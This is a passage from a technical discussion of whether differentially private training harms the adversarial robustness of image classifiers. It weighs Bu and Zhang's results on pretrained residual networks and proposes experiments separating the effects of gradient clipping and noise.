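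The number of trained weights could explain much of the rest. When only one layer is trained, the noise cannot disturb the pretrained features. When Bu and Zhang trained all layers of a pretrained residual network on photographs of faces, adversarial accuracy at 2/255 was about 1% with or without privacy, although they had not tuned these runs for robustness. They also report that, for a small convolutional network without pretraining, no non-private version beat the private ones on both clean accuracy and robustness at once, though this does not mean the private networks were more robust.

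A decisive experiment would train all layers of the same network with clipping only, noise only, both and neither. It would tune the step size for each case and use AutoAttack to compare the robustness of networks with similar clean accuracy. Another run could restrict the added noise to combinations of the examples' gradients, with the same total variance. If that network were more robust than one with equal noise in every direction, the drift of unused weights would be a likely cause of the harm.
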